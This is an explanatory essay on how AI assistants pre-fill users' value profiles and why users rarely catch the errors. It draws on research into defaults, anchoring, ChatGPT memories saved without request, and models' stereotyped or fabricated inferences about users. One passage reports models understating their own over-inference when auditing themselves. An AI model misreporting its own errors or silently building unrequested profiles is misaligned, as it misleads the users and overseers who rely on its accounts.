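# Default effects and anchoring when users review value profiles pre-filled by AI

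## How an AI fills in a value profile from a few answers

A value profile is a list of statements or ratings about what matters to a person, which an AI system uses when it acts or answers for that person. People can write the profile themselves, or an AI system can take a few answers from a sign-up form or some past conversations, infer the rest of the profile, and ask the user to check it. A pre-filled entry is a line that the system inferred and the user can change.

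An AI-drafted profile saves the user some work, but a wrong guess stays in it until somebody notices and changes it. Psychologists and economists have documented several habits that get in the way of such corrections: people tend to leave pre-selected options alone, answer near the first number they see, and agree with statements put to them. Most of this research is not about values, and how far it applies to them is an open question.

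### Nineteen values, six ratings

Psychology offers a well-tested format for a profile of this kind. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. The current version of his theory distinguishes 19 values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the questionnaire that measures them on 53,472 people. It has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes another person in one sentence, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A 2 means "not like me" and a 5 means "like me", while 3 and 4 stand for slight and moderate similarity.

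The table lists 16 of the 19 values in their four groups. The other three, humility, face (the wish to avoid humiliation) and hedonism, lie on the borders between groups. The sample items come from the women's form used in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of chatbots.

| Group | Values | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (dependability, caring); universalism (tolerance, concern, nature) | It is important to her to care for nature. |
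| Conservation | Conformity (rules, interpersonal); tradition; security (personal, societal) | It is important to her to obey all the laws. |
| Self-enhancement | Power (resources, dominance); achievement | It is important to her to be wealthy. |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought, action); stimulation | It is important to her to develop her own opinions. |

The values form a circle in which neighbours go together and opposites conflict. Schwartz concludes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) that the link between values and another trait therefore usually weakens step by step around the circle. Religiosity, for example, is most strongly associated with tradition and least with hedonism. A system that knows only that someone goes to church can therefore raise tradition, lower hedonism and place the other values in between. Over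 a thousand churchgoers, its guesses will probably beat chance, but they can still be badly wrong for any one person.

The scale has two ratings for dissimilarity and four for similarity because, as Schwartz and Cieciuch explain, people tend to find it socially desirable to call values important. A 2, which expresses dissimilarity, is therefore a rather strong claim. In the European Social Survey's version of the scale, which the German social science institute GESIS documents, the order is reversed and a 2 means "Like me", so users could easily misread a review screen that showed only numbers.

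One wrong answer can also change a value's score a lot. Yun and colleagues scored each value by taking the mean of its three items and subtracting the person's mean over all 57 items, which gives the value's importance relative to the person's other values. Suppose a woman would answer 5 on all three nature items and would average 4 over the whole questionnaire. Her nature score would be +1. If the AI wrongly fills in one of those items as 2, her nature mean drops to 4, while her overall mean drops by only about 0.05 (3/57). Her nature score falls to about +0.05, so the profile shows nature as about average in importance to her, when it is actually a priority.

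The need for pre-filling is questionable, since according to Schwartz 90 per cent of respondents finish the 57 items in four to eight minutes. Pre-filling also changes the task. The questionnaire never mentions values, on the assumption that people may not have put their own into words. Respondents instead compare a stranger with themselves, which keeps their attention on what the stranger finds important. A user who sees a rating already filled in has to assess somebody else's judgement of her.

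### From evidence to later answers

An AI can build a value profile from a user's answers to sign-up questions, from chats, or from memories, which are notes an assistant keeps about the user between conversations. Yun and colleagues used chats. Their 20 participants talked for about a month with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it 159 messages each on average. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and contained nothing about values.

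After the chats, a language model went through each log a few messages at a time and picked out topics, 2,207 across all participants, along with the messages that supported them. A model then used the same logs to predict how each participant would answer all 57 of Schwartz's items, and gave its reasoning for each answer. Participants had mostly chatted about work, friends and games, and the evidence was uneven. Only 138 topics fell under culture, compared with 517 under people, so a model may have little evidence for rating someone's attachment to tradition. It still produces a rating, which looks the same on the page as one based on twenty messages.

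Yun and colleagues then had each participant review the predicted profile, shown as a radar chart with one spoke per value. Participants could open the reasoning item by item. The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT is a settings page where users can delete any memory, as an OpenAI manager told Axios in *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Garimella writes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that they will do so "only if you know to look".

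Applying the profile is the last and least visible step. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, an analysis on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that ChatGPT's saved memories are placed in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. From there they can influence an answer on any subject. In Garimella's example, a detail that a user mentions while asking for dinner ideas resurfaces when the user asks about work or money.

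Yun and colleagues had a model answer five questions in each participant's name, using the 19 value scores from that participant's own questionnaire. Two of the questions, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom, were the same for everyone. The participant had written the other three as questions to put to a possible new friend. Participants then rated the answers on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", without knowing where each answer came from. On average, answers based on their own scores were rated 73 per cent of the way up the scale, compared with 51 per cent for answers from a random persona and 35 per cent for answers from a persona designed as their opposite. With 20 participants, the exact figures deserve little weight, but their order suggests that the contents of a profile steer what a model writes for someone, even when those contents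 are wrong.

### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at such inferences in everyday use. The researchers analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person had obtained a copy of their own data under European data protection law and then donated it. All had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days of active use. The researchers traced every memory ChatGPT had saved to the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 people.

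To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, they searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4 per cent, contained one, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent without a detectable request. That figure could be somewhat too high, because a keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, and the phrases that the paper lists are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. A second study makes a large error unlikely. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in four languages, allowed for typing errors, and classed over 95 per cent of the memory entries as automatic.

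An entry that nobody asked for can still be accurate. Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories are grounded in what users had said, and they take this as a sign of faithful representation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history, which here includes memories ChatGPT had written earlier. The overlap is 63 per cent with the user's own messages in the same conversation and 47 per cent with the triggering message alone. An entry can also reuse a user's words but change their meaning. When one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a plausible guess. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the conversations. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences and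 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported.

Fifty-two per cent of the entries contained a psychological judgement about what the user wants, intends, feels, knows or believes. GPT-4o also did this sorting, and agreed with human annotators 93 per cent of the time on a smaller sample. Desires appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries and beliefs in only 11 per cent. Values count as beliefs under this scheme, as do a person's self-concept and picture of reality, so at most about 6 per cent of all entries (11 per cent of 52 per cent) could be about values.

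The ChatGPT memories in this study are raw material for a value profile, but they are a long way from being one. A system needs a further inference to turn a note that a user "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet" into a rating for personal security or achievement, and the overlap figures do not cover that step. Each of the 2,050 entries is a separate note with a message behind it. In 2026, however, OpenAI announced a memory feature named "Dreaming", which, according to the passage that Zaman and Hoque quote, works in the background and draws on many conversations at once to build up a picture of the user. This may make it harder to trace a statement to anything the user typed.

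### Mara's profile

In an invented example, Mara signs up for an AI assistant that will draft letters and answer routine questions in her name. It asks what she does for a living, how she spends her Sundays and what she wants help with. She replies that she runs a farm, that she goes to church and then eats with her family, and that she wants to hand off the paperwork. The assistant returns a profile with 20 entries, each a shortened item from Schwartz's questionnaire with a rating from 1 to 6. Eight of the ratings are wrong. For example, the assistant rates "Care for nature" 2 ("not like me"), but Mara would have chosen 5 ("like me").

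Nothing in Mara's three answers concerns nature, so the 2 can only come from what the model associates with farmers, churchgoers, or perhaps people who complain about paperwork. Mara cannot tell which. The 40 per cent error rate is part of the invented example, not an estimate of how often real systems go wrong.

"Wrong" here means clearly different from the rating Mara would have given on a blank form. That rating is itself imprecise. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the full questionnaire, with three items per value, measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, and a single item is bound to be noisier. A one-point gap might therefore be noise, but a three-point gap from the dissimilar side of the scale to the similar side is harder to attribute to noise.

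Once the assistant starts using the 20 entries, they become Mara's effective profile, which is the profile the system acts on whether or not the user has checked it. Her endorsed profile contains only the entries she has read and would stand by. If she never opens the review screen, her effective profile has 20 entries and her endorsed profile has none. If she instead reads six entries, corrects two errors and presses a button that accepts everything, the assistant records 20 accepted entries, even though she has judged only six of them and six errors are still in use.

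### Four ways for an error to survive

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and on Mara's form the default for nature is 2. The default effect is the rise in an option's share of choices caused by making it the default. To measure it, a researcher could give one group of users the form with a 2 already filled in and a similar group the same form left blank. If 30 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second ended up with a 2, the default effect would be 20 percentage points. Defaults take effect on every line Mara skips, and on the whole profile if she never opens the review screen.

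Status-quo bias is a preference for the current state of things that is stronger than its merits explain. It is one possible cause of a default effect, but a default can also stay in place because someone forgot about the review screen, without preferring anything. Mara shows status-quo bias only if she reads the 2, sees that she could change it, and keeps it because it is already there.

Users who do make corrections are subject to anchoring, in which a number or answer seen first pulls later judgements towards it. Mara may decide that 2 is too low and change it to 4, when she would have entered 5 on a blank form. A third of the original gap remains, but this is hard to detect because the assistant's records show an entry that she inspected and changed, which looks like excellent evidence of her view.

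Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, affects how Mara responds to an entry. It can lead to false confirmation, in which a person accepts a wrong statement about herself as correct. The direction of its effect depends on the wording of the screen. If the assistant writes "You do not put much weight on caring for nature" and asks whether that is right, agreeing leaves the error in place. If it shows Schwartz's sentence about the person who cares for nature and asks Mara for a rating, the same tendency pushes her towards "like me", which is accurate here but would be a distortion for any value she cares little about. Subtracting a person's own average, as Yun and colleagues did, removes a bias that is equal across all items, but it does not correct a yes to a single wrong sentence.

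## Which pre-filled values are wrong, and for whom

Eight of the 20 ratings in Mara's profile are wrong, possibly for different reasons. Her 2 for nature is based on a stereotype about farmers or churchgoers, not on evidence. Another rating might be invented. A 5 for "Be wealthy", for example, would have no support in what she said or in any common belief about farmers. The assistant might also have treated silence as indifference. Mara never mentioned forming her own opinions because nobody asked, and a system that looks for signs of each value could easily enter a 2 when it finds none.

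If a form requires a rating for every value, the AI may rate a value as unimportant because the user never mentioned it, when the accurate entry would be a blank. Chat logs don't solve this, because people can care a great deal about tradition and never bring it up with a chatbot.

All of these errors look alike on the review screen because each appears as a single digit. If the assistant also gives its reasons, Mara can probably spot an invention most easily, because she knows she has no plans to expand the farm. A stereotype is harder to catch because the reason given is often a true fact, such as her churchgoing, which makes the rating seem justified. Misread silence is probably the hardest to catch, since there is no statement for her to dispute.

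### How often models guess

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured stereotyped and invented claims with a test called MirageBench. It has 150 fictional users, each with 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies, personality and diet. The model being tested is given only three facts, worded as the user might mention them to an assistant. For Alex Chen, a software engineer, these are a job at a start-up in Seattle, a climbing trip, and a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The model then writes the user's dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a letter of recommendation, picks a $100 birthday present, describes the user's home, and names the user's main source of stress.

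Twelve models from seven families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, made 143,616 claims in these tasks. A further model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge and gave every claim one of four labels:

- Grounded claims restate what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotype claims rely on beliefs about a group or occupation, for example that a software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design.
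- Fabricated claims have no basis at all, for example that Alex wants to meet someone with the same passion for adventure.

Sun and colleagues group stereotype and fabricated claims as over-inference, meaning claims that the user's own words do not support. Over-inference rates ranged from 35 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49 per cent (Qwen3-8B). On average across models, 31.1 per cent of claims were fabricated and 10.5 per cent were stereotypes.

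To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 400 of the claims, 100 from each category, without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 90 per cent of the labels, and on 95 per cent of the decisions about whether a claim was over-inference. The annotator was somewhat stricter. Of the 100 claims the judge had accepted as reasonable, the annotator classed 14 as over-inference. Thirteen of the 41 disagreements were about whether a claim was stereotype or fabrication, so the total for over-inference is more reliable than the separate figures for those two categories. Because there was only one annotator, it is also unclear whether other people would label the claims the same way.

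These rates do not transfer directly to value profiles. None of the 15 attributes is a value, and some of the tasks encourage embellishment. For example, the model is told to make the letter of recommendation convincing. The rates also varied a lot by task, with 27 per cent over-inference for choosing a present, where a model can start from a stated hobby, and 58 per cent for describing the home. Filling in 20 ratings from three answers seems closer to describing the home, because most of the ratings concern things the user never mentioned.

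A system could try to warn users about its least supported guesses. Sun and colleagues had each of 12 models audit its own claims for over-inference. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 per cent of its claims, while the judge flagged 49 per cent. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58 per cent, compared with the judge's 43 per cent. Models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most, although with so few models this pattern could be chance. The audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.58 and 0.83 at identifying the responses with the most over-inference.

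### Unsupported claims can be true

Even if Alex Chen lives in a modern flat, the claim that Alex does counts as over-inference because the model had no information to support it. The over-inference rate therefore measures how often a model makes unsupported claims, but a user reviewing a profile has to correct only the ones that are wrong.

Fifty of the personas fit common stereotypes, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another 50 defy them, like Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively, and the last 50 are neutral. Over-inference was 44.8 per cent for the stereotypical personas, 43.9 per cent for the neutral ones and 37.0 per cent for the counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models guessed more about the stereotypical personas than about the counter-stereotypical ones, and stereotype claims account for about two-thirds of the gap between those two groups.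 A likely reason is that the three facts given about Derek, which include a hand-knitted scarf and a 500-pound deadlift, don't fit a familiar type, so a model has less to extrapolate from.

A stereotype is likely to be wrong about someone who does not fit it, so unusual people do not necessarily get more accurate profiles. The need for correction depends on how often claims contradicted the persona's true attributes in each group. The judge had those attributes and marked each claim as correct, incorrect, partially correct or unverifiable, but Sun and colleagues do not publish the results by group. The closest figure comes from a separate stage, in which models listed what they could infer from the three facts and gave their reasoning. There the judge marked 0.7 to 4.6 per cent "incorrect", but the paper does not break this down by group either.

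Stereotypical personas have more unsupported claims (44.8 per cent against 37.0), but counter-stereotypical personas could easily have more false ones. If only unsupported claims are false, this happens once an unsupported claim is more than 1.21 times as likely to be wrong for a counter-stereotypical persona as for a stereotypical one (44.8/37.0). With hypothetical error rates of 30 per cent for unsupported claims about stereotypical personas and 60 per cent for those about counter-stereotypical ones, about 13 per cent of all claims would be false in the first group and 22 per cent in the second.

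Mara may be worse off than Derek. His three facts show that he is unusual, but hers (the farm, church, Sunday meals with the family) fit the stereotype, and she did not mention what sets her apart. A model would probably treat her as typical and guess freely.

### Old guesses stay in memory

Wrong guesses would do less damage if later conversation displaced them. Sun and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with two personas and eight rounds of conversation. The model updated its notes on the user after each round. In nine of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew almost linearly, by roughly 5 to 15 per round. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Seven models dropped 5 per cent or less of their entries from one round to the next, but Qwen3-8B dropped 70 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano dropped 82 per cent.

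Sun and colleagues warn that two personas are too few for precise counts, and that they had instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. That instruction explains part of the growth, but not the lack of retractions, which it allowed. The researchers saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its notes on a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If assistants in everyday use behave like this, Mara can't count on correcting her profile just by talking about the hedges she has planted, and would have to change the entry herself.

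### Answers that fit the group better than the person

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' guesses with the answers of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. Each model answered 55 of the survey's questions on behalf of each respondent, first with no information and then with demographic details such as age, education and occupation. The details improved the answers of five models, in some cases only slightly. For GPT-5.1, for example, the average correlation with the respondent's own answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

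The researchers then worked out the typical answers of each respondent's demographic group and checked whether the model's answers or the respondent's own were closer to them. If a model's answers varied as much as a real group member's, the model's would be closer for about half of the respondents. GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81 per cent of respondents, and the figures for the five models that the details had helped ranged from 55 to 83 per cent.

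Some of this is unavoidable, because with little information the guess with the smallest expected error lies near the middle of the group. Even an ideal model would probably exceed 50 per cent. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) estimated how much flattening is unavoidable. Models predicted people's answers to six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries, using a description of each person of about 60 words that covered matters such as religion and trust in others. Ziaei calculated that an ideal guesser with the same descriptions would preserve about 31 per cent of the spread in people's answers. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on the survey, preserved 50 per cent overall and 70 to 87 per cent in the five Western countries, but only 11 per cent in Nigeria. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya it preserved less than the ideal guesser would, so it missed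 differences that the descriptions could have revealed.

Models can understate differences within a group while exaggerating those between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer for respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. On the World Values Survey questions, no model got more than 28 per cent of individual answers right, whereas guessing the most common answer for each demographic group got about 39 per cent right.

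More information about the user does not necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the demographic list with a conversation about careers or investments, the share of respondents for whom GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group fell from 81 to 32 per cent. Its accuracy also fell, to slightly below its level with no information about the user, so its answers had moved away from the group without moving towards the person. This was a weak test, though, because language models had written the conversations from the same demographic details, so they contained little evidence of what the respondents thought.

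In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the predictions scored 0.748. Predictions from 14 demographic details alone scored 0.746. The longer record helped somewhat in telling people apart, raising the average correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.15 to 0.20, but that is still weak. The new studies covered subjects from luxury goods to privacy, and a record that deals directly with a person's values might give better predictions.

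### Who has the most to correct

Always predicting the most common answer in a respondent's country would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time on Ziaei's questions, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best model. This method uses nothing about the respondent except their country, and it is wrong for everyone who doesn't give the most common answer.

If a 20-entry value profile worked this way, the average user would have about seven wrong entries. A user who shares the majority view on 18 of the values would have only two and could skip the review with little harm, but a user who shares it on eight would have 12. The system treats both users identically, and its average accuracy doesn't show the difference. Ziaei's best model was about equally accurate in Nigeria (61 per cent) and the Netherlands (59 per cent), although it preserved 11 per cent of the spread in one country and 70 per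 cent in the other.

For atypical users, the errors also fall in the worst places, because a guess based on a group is wrong where the person differs from it. Mara has to correct the entries on which she differs from other churchgoing farmers. If she leaves them alone, the assistant will write letters that express more conventional values than hers.

Users may have to correct a pre-filled profile even on points they have already told the system. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested conversations in which users stated their gender or ethnicity but had interests stereotypical of another group. An explicit statement generally made the models rely less on stereotypes. For some users, however, including non-binary and white users, a model's internal state matched the group suggested by their interests more often (56 to 74 per cent) than the group they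 had named (24 to 39 per cent).

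## Whether users open the profile at all

Mara can't correct any of her eight wrong ratings unless she opens the review screen. Suppose the assistant tells her her profile is ready and offers two buttons, "Review profile" and "Write a letter". She needs to write to the council about a blocked drain, so she presses "Write a letter", and from then on the assistant uses all 20 entries. She never reads the entries, so their wording makes no difference to her.

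### What a review costs and what it gains

A review is worth Mara's time if

N × q × v > c

where N is the number of wrong entries, q is the share of them she would notice and fix, v is the time each correction would save her later, and c is the time the review takes. Time is a crude measure of what is at stake, since a letter that misstates her views could also embarrass her, but it keeps the sum simple.

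At the pace Schwartz reports for his questionnaire, 20 ratings take between one and a half and three minutes. If Mara needs another two minutes to find the page, the review takes her about five minutes. Suppose she would fix half of the errors, and each correction would save her three minutes of rewriting letters over the next year. If the profile has eight errors, she fixes four and saves 12 minutes, more than twice the time the review takes.

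Mara can't know that there are eight errors until she does the review, though. If she expects one, the review seems to gain her only a minute and a half, and skipping it is reasonable. On these invented figures, a review would look worthwhile only if she expected at least four errors.

She may not discover a wrong rating by using the assistant, either. A letter that leaves out her concern for the hedges can still be competent, so she has to notice what is missing. If she does, she may simply add a sentence about the hedges without suspecting that a rating is wrong. When the assistant answers routine questions in her name without showing her the answers, she has nothing to notice. Users with unusual values, who probably have the most to correct, also can't tell that the system assumed they were typical.

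If Mara checked three entries at random and could recognise an error when she saw one, she would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. If the profile had only one error, the chance would be 15 per cent. Three entries take less than half a minute to read, so most of the effort is in finding the page and deciding to go there.

### Employees who did nothing about their pensions

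In *The Power of Suggestion*, the classic measurement of inaction, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large US company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement account into which people pay part of their salary. Employees hired before April 1998 had to sign up. The company automatically enrolled those hired later, paying 3 per cent of their salary into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out or chose something else.

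By mid-1999, 86 per cent of the people hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before it. The default effect was therefore about 37 percentage points, even though the earlier group had worked at the company longer. The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, but differences between recruits from neighbouring years are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

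Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had picked. This is closer to Mara's case, because her assistant has also filled in the details. Madrian and Shea attribute the employees' behaviour partly to inertia and partly to their taking the default as investment advice. Mara can't take a rating as advice if she hasn't seen it, so only inertia is relevant to an unopened profile.

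The 37-point figure does not carry over to value profiles. Employees had more reason to act than Mara does, since their own savings were at stake and the deductions came out of their pay. They also faced a harder task, because choosing a savings rate and a fund takes some financial knowledge, whereas Mara only has to say whether she cares about nature. She might also open her profile out of curiosity, which is unlikely to make an employee read about a money market fund. But in both cases, a large share of people can leave an important setting alone for months.

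### Facebook's list of interests

Facebook offers a closer parallel, because it inferred a list of interests for each user and let users inspect it. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019), the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 US adults with Facebook accounts in autumn 2018. Respondents logged in, went to their "Your ad preferences" page and answered questions about what they found there. Eighty-eight per cent found that Facebook had put them into categories for advertisers, and six in ten had at least ten categories.

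Seventy-four per cent of respondents said they had not known that the list existed, and 12 per cent said they had. Among people who had a list, 84 per cent had not known about it. So at most about one in seven of them could have looked at it before the survey, and the real share was probably lower, since people can know about the list without opening it.

Hitlin and colleagues call the page relatively easy to find, though reaching it on a computer meant going through a drop-down menu, the settings, the ads section and two more tabs. Respondents had written directions, but the researchers still discarded 77 of the 1,040 completed surveys because the respondents had rushed, could not log in or could not find the right page.

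Of all respondents, 59 per cent called their list very or somewhat accurate, and 27 per cent called it not very or not at all accurate. Among respondents who had a list, about 31 per cent considered it inaccurate, and 84 per cent had not previously known about it. At least 15 per cent of this group must therefore fall into both categories. If awareness and accuracy were unrelated, that share would be about 26 per cent.

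Facebook also gave 51 per cent of respondents a political label, which is closer to a value than an interest in cooking is. Of these, 27 per cent said the label described them badly. The share was 20 per cent among self-described liberals, 25 per cent among conservatives and 36 per cent among moderates, so moderates had the most reason to check.

The survey is an imperfect guide to value profiles. Respondents judged the list as a whole, so someone who called it "somewhat accurate" may still have seen several wrong lines. Pew also relied on self-reports, without access to people's accounts. The stakes were low too, because a wrong interest mostly leads to an irrelevant advertisement. A wrong value can end up in a letter with Mara's name on it, and users who understood that might open their profiles more often.

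People seemed to care about errors once they had seen them. Of those who found their list inaccurate, 78 per cent were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, compared with 48 per cent of those who found it accurate. This fits the idea that people see the benefit of a review only after doing it, although people who already distrusted Facebook may also have judged its list more harshly.

### Memory pages in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

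OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published any figures on how often people open or edit their assistants' memory pages. Google could probably produce them, since its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists interaction logs among the data it collects. Organisations that buy Claude for their staff would find it harder because, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the audit logs do not record individual members' edits to memory.

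Many users have a memory page they didn't ask for. Claude's memory is on by default for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Google also turned on learning from past chats by default, as it announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Android Authority reports that Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data, was off by default at launch.

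The companies' help pages describe the following controls. Some depend on the user's plan, region or settings.

| Product | What users can see | How they correct it | How they delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, memory summary | A broad summary that may omit details | Type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it | Remove the item, then the chats, files and saved memories behind it |
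| ChatGPT, saved memories (older version) | A list of separate memories | Edit a memory where the option exists, or tell ChatGPT | Delete the memory; deleting the chat alone may leave it in place |
| Claude, topics | A list of topics to open and read | Edit the topic, or tell Claude | Delete the topic; deleting the chat alone leaves it in place |
| Claude, summary (older version, some Enterprise users) | One summary, updated daily | Ask Claude to change it | Delete the conversations behind it |
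| Gemini | A memory summary for eligible users, and information they asked Gemini to save | Make changes in the summary; edit saved entries one by one | Delete saved entries; for facts from connected apps, delete every chat that contains them |

Claude's current version gives users the most direct access, since they can open a topic, rewrite it and see the result. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also gives them a reason to do so. A user who corrects her company's old name once gets the right name in every later conversation, which amounts to saying that v is large. But she would probably have noticed the old name without opening the profile, and the same is not true of a wrong value.

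Claude does not save religious beliefs or politics unless the user opts in. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, so they learn of the entry without having to look for it. For everyone else, the memory page lacks some of the best evidence about values. A system that built a value profile from Mara's topics might have no record that she goes to church, and could wrongly infer that she is indifferent to tradition.

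Users of Claude's older summary can read it but have to ask Claude to change the existing text. Google may be planning something similar for Gemini. In an unreleased version of a settings page, Android Authority found an entry called "Personal snapshot", which opened a chat and asked Gemini "What do you know about me?" The user would then correct the answer in conversation. Asking is easy, but a careful user has to come back later to check that the assistant understood her, which adds to the effort of the review.

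ChatGPT's summary falls in between. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can edit it by typing a correction or highlighting the passage they object to. But the summary can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses, including some from sources it does not display individually. Even a user who reads every line may therefore miss an error, which lowers q and makes opening the page less worthwhile. She may also choose "Don't mention this again" and think she has removed a wrong statement, when ChatGPT will only refer to it less and the original source stays in place.

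Some users preferred the older list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the change "really disruptive" because they had relied on saved memories as a set of fixed instructions. People who write on a forum about memory settings aren't typical users, but the complaint shows that at least some users manage their entries closely.

Users may also notice an error from an answer without ever visiting the memory page. ChatGPT can show sources under a reply, such as a saved memory or an old chat, though OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that shaped it. Google relies partly on the same route, and its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* asks people to give a "thumbs down" to responses that connect unrelated topics. Android Authority gives the example of a parent whom Gemini takes for a golf lover but who only goes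 along to support a child. If Gemini suggested a golf holiday, the parent would quickly notice the mistake. An error in Mara's rating for nature would be harder to notice and report this way, because the rating is more likely to affect what the assistant leaves out.

### What an unopened profile reveals about agreement

Leaving a profile unopened is evidence that the user is satisfied with it only if people with bad profiles are more likely to open them than people with good ones. When users have no idea how accurate their profiles are, both groups open them equally often, so unopened profiles contain as many errors on average as profiles in general.

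A few odd letters may make some users suspicious enough to open their profiles. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 users have seriously wrong profiles and that 20 per cent of them open their profiles, compared with 10 per cent of the other 500. That leaves 400 seriously wrong profiles and 450 others unopened. Of the unopened profiles, 47 per cent are seriously wrong, barely less than the 50 per cent among all users.

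Leaving a profile unopened is better evidence that it is accurate when errors are easy to notice and users know where to fix them. If 90 per cent of the 500 people with bad profiles opened them, only 50 bad profiles would remain unopened alongside the 450 good ones, and the error rate among unopened profiles would fall to 10 per cent. That many people could open their profiles if the error were a misspelt name at the bottom of every letter. Most values are less visible, and most Facebook users did not know there was a page to open.

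The pension figures support the same conclusion. Judging by the earlier recruits, about 49 of every 86 employees enrolled under the new system would have joined anyway, and the other 37 were enrolled because of the default. The company could not tell from the enrolment list which employees belonged to which group, but it could estimate the size of each by comparing recruits from before and after the change. An assistant that pre-fills everyone's profile has no group without the default to compare against.

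A user who hasn't opened her profile either doesn't know that she can or hasn't yet found a strong enough reason to look. Her not opening it is no evidence of what she thinks about any particular entry. Even if she does open it, the records may not distinguish entries she has read and approved from entries she has never seen, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe ways to change or remove what their assistants remember, but no way to mark an entry as correct.

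## Why users keep a pre-selected answer they have read

Suppose Mara does open the review screen and reads "Care for nature: 2", with the note "inferred from your answers" beneath it. She leaves the 2 in place, although she would have entered a 5 on a blank form. Unlike employees who never got round to their pension settings, she has seen the entry and could change it with a tap.

### Effort, advice and ownership

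Effort is the simplest explanation. Mara can keep the 2 without doing anything, but to change it she has to decide which number would be better and tap it. People may also read a pre-selected option as a recommendation from whoever designed the form, or they may treat it as something they already own, so choosing anything else feels like giving it up.

Ownership is closest to status-quo bias, which the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described in 1988. *Default pull*, a paper that cites them, gives the example of people who keep their pension provider when new options appear, even though most people choosing for the first time prefer the new options.

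Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three explanations with a story about light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 new bulbs. Some were told the bulbs were incandescent, at $9 for the set, and others that they were efficient fluorescent bulbs, at $54. The contractor offered to swap them for the other type without charging for labour. Among 190 participants, 44 per cent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20 per cent when fluorescent bulbs were.

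Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts and marked each one as for or against a type of bulb. Afterwards they rated possible reasons for their choice, for example that it was easier or that the contractor seemed to want it. These ratings did not predict who kept the default, but the thoughts did. People tended to think of the installed bulbs' advantages first, and to come up with more of them. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people look for reasons for one option and then the other, and that the reasons they find first make later ones harder to recall.

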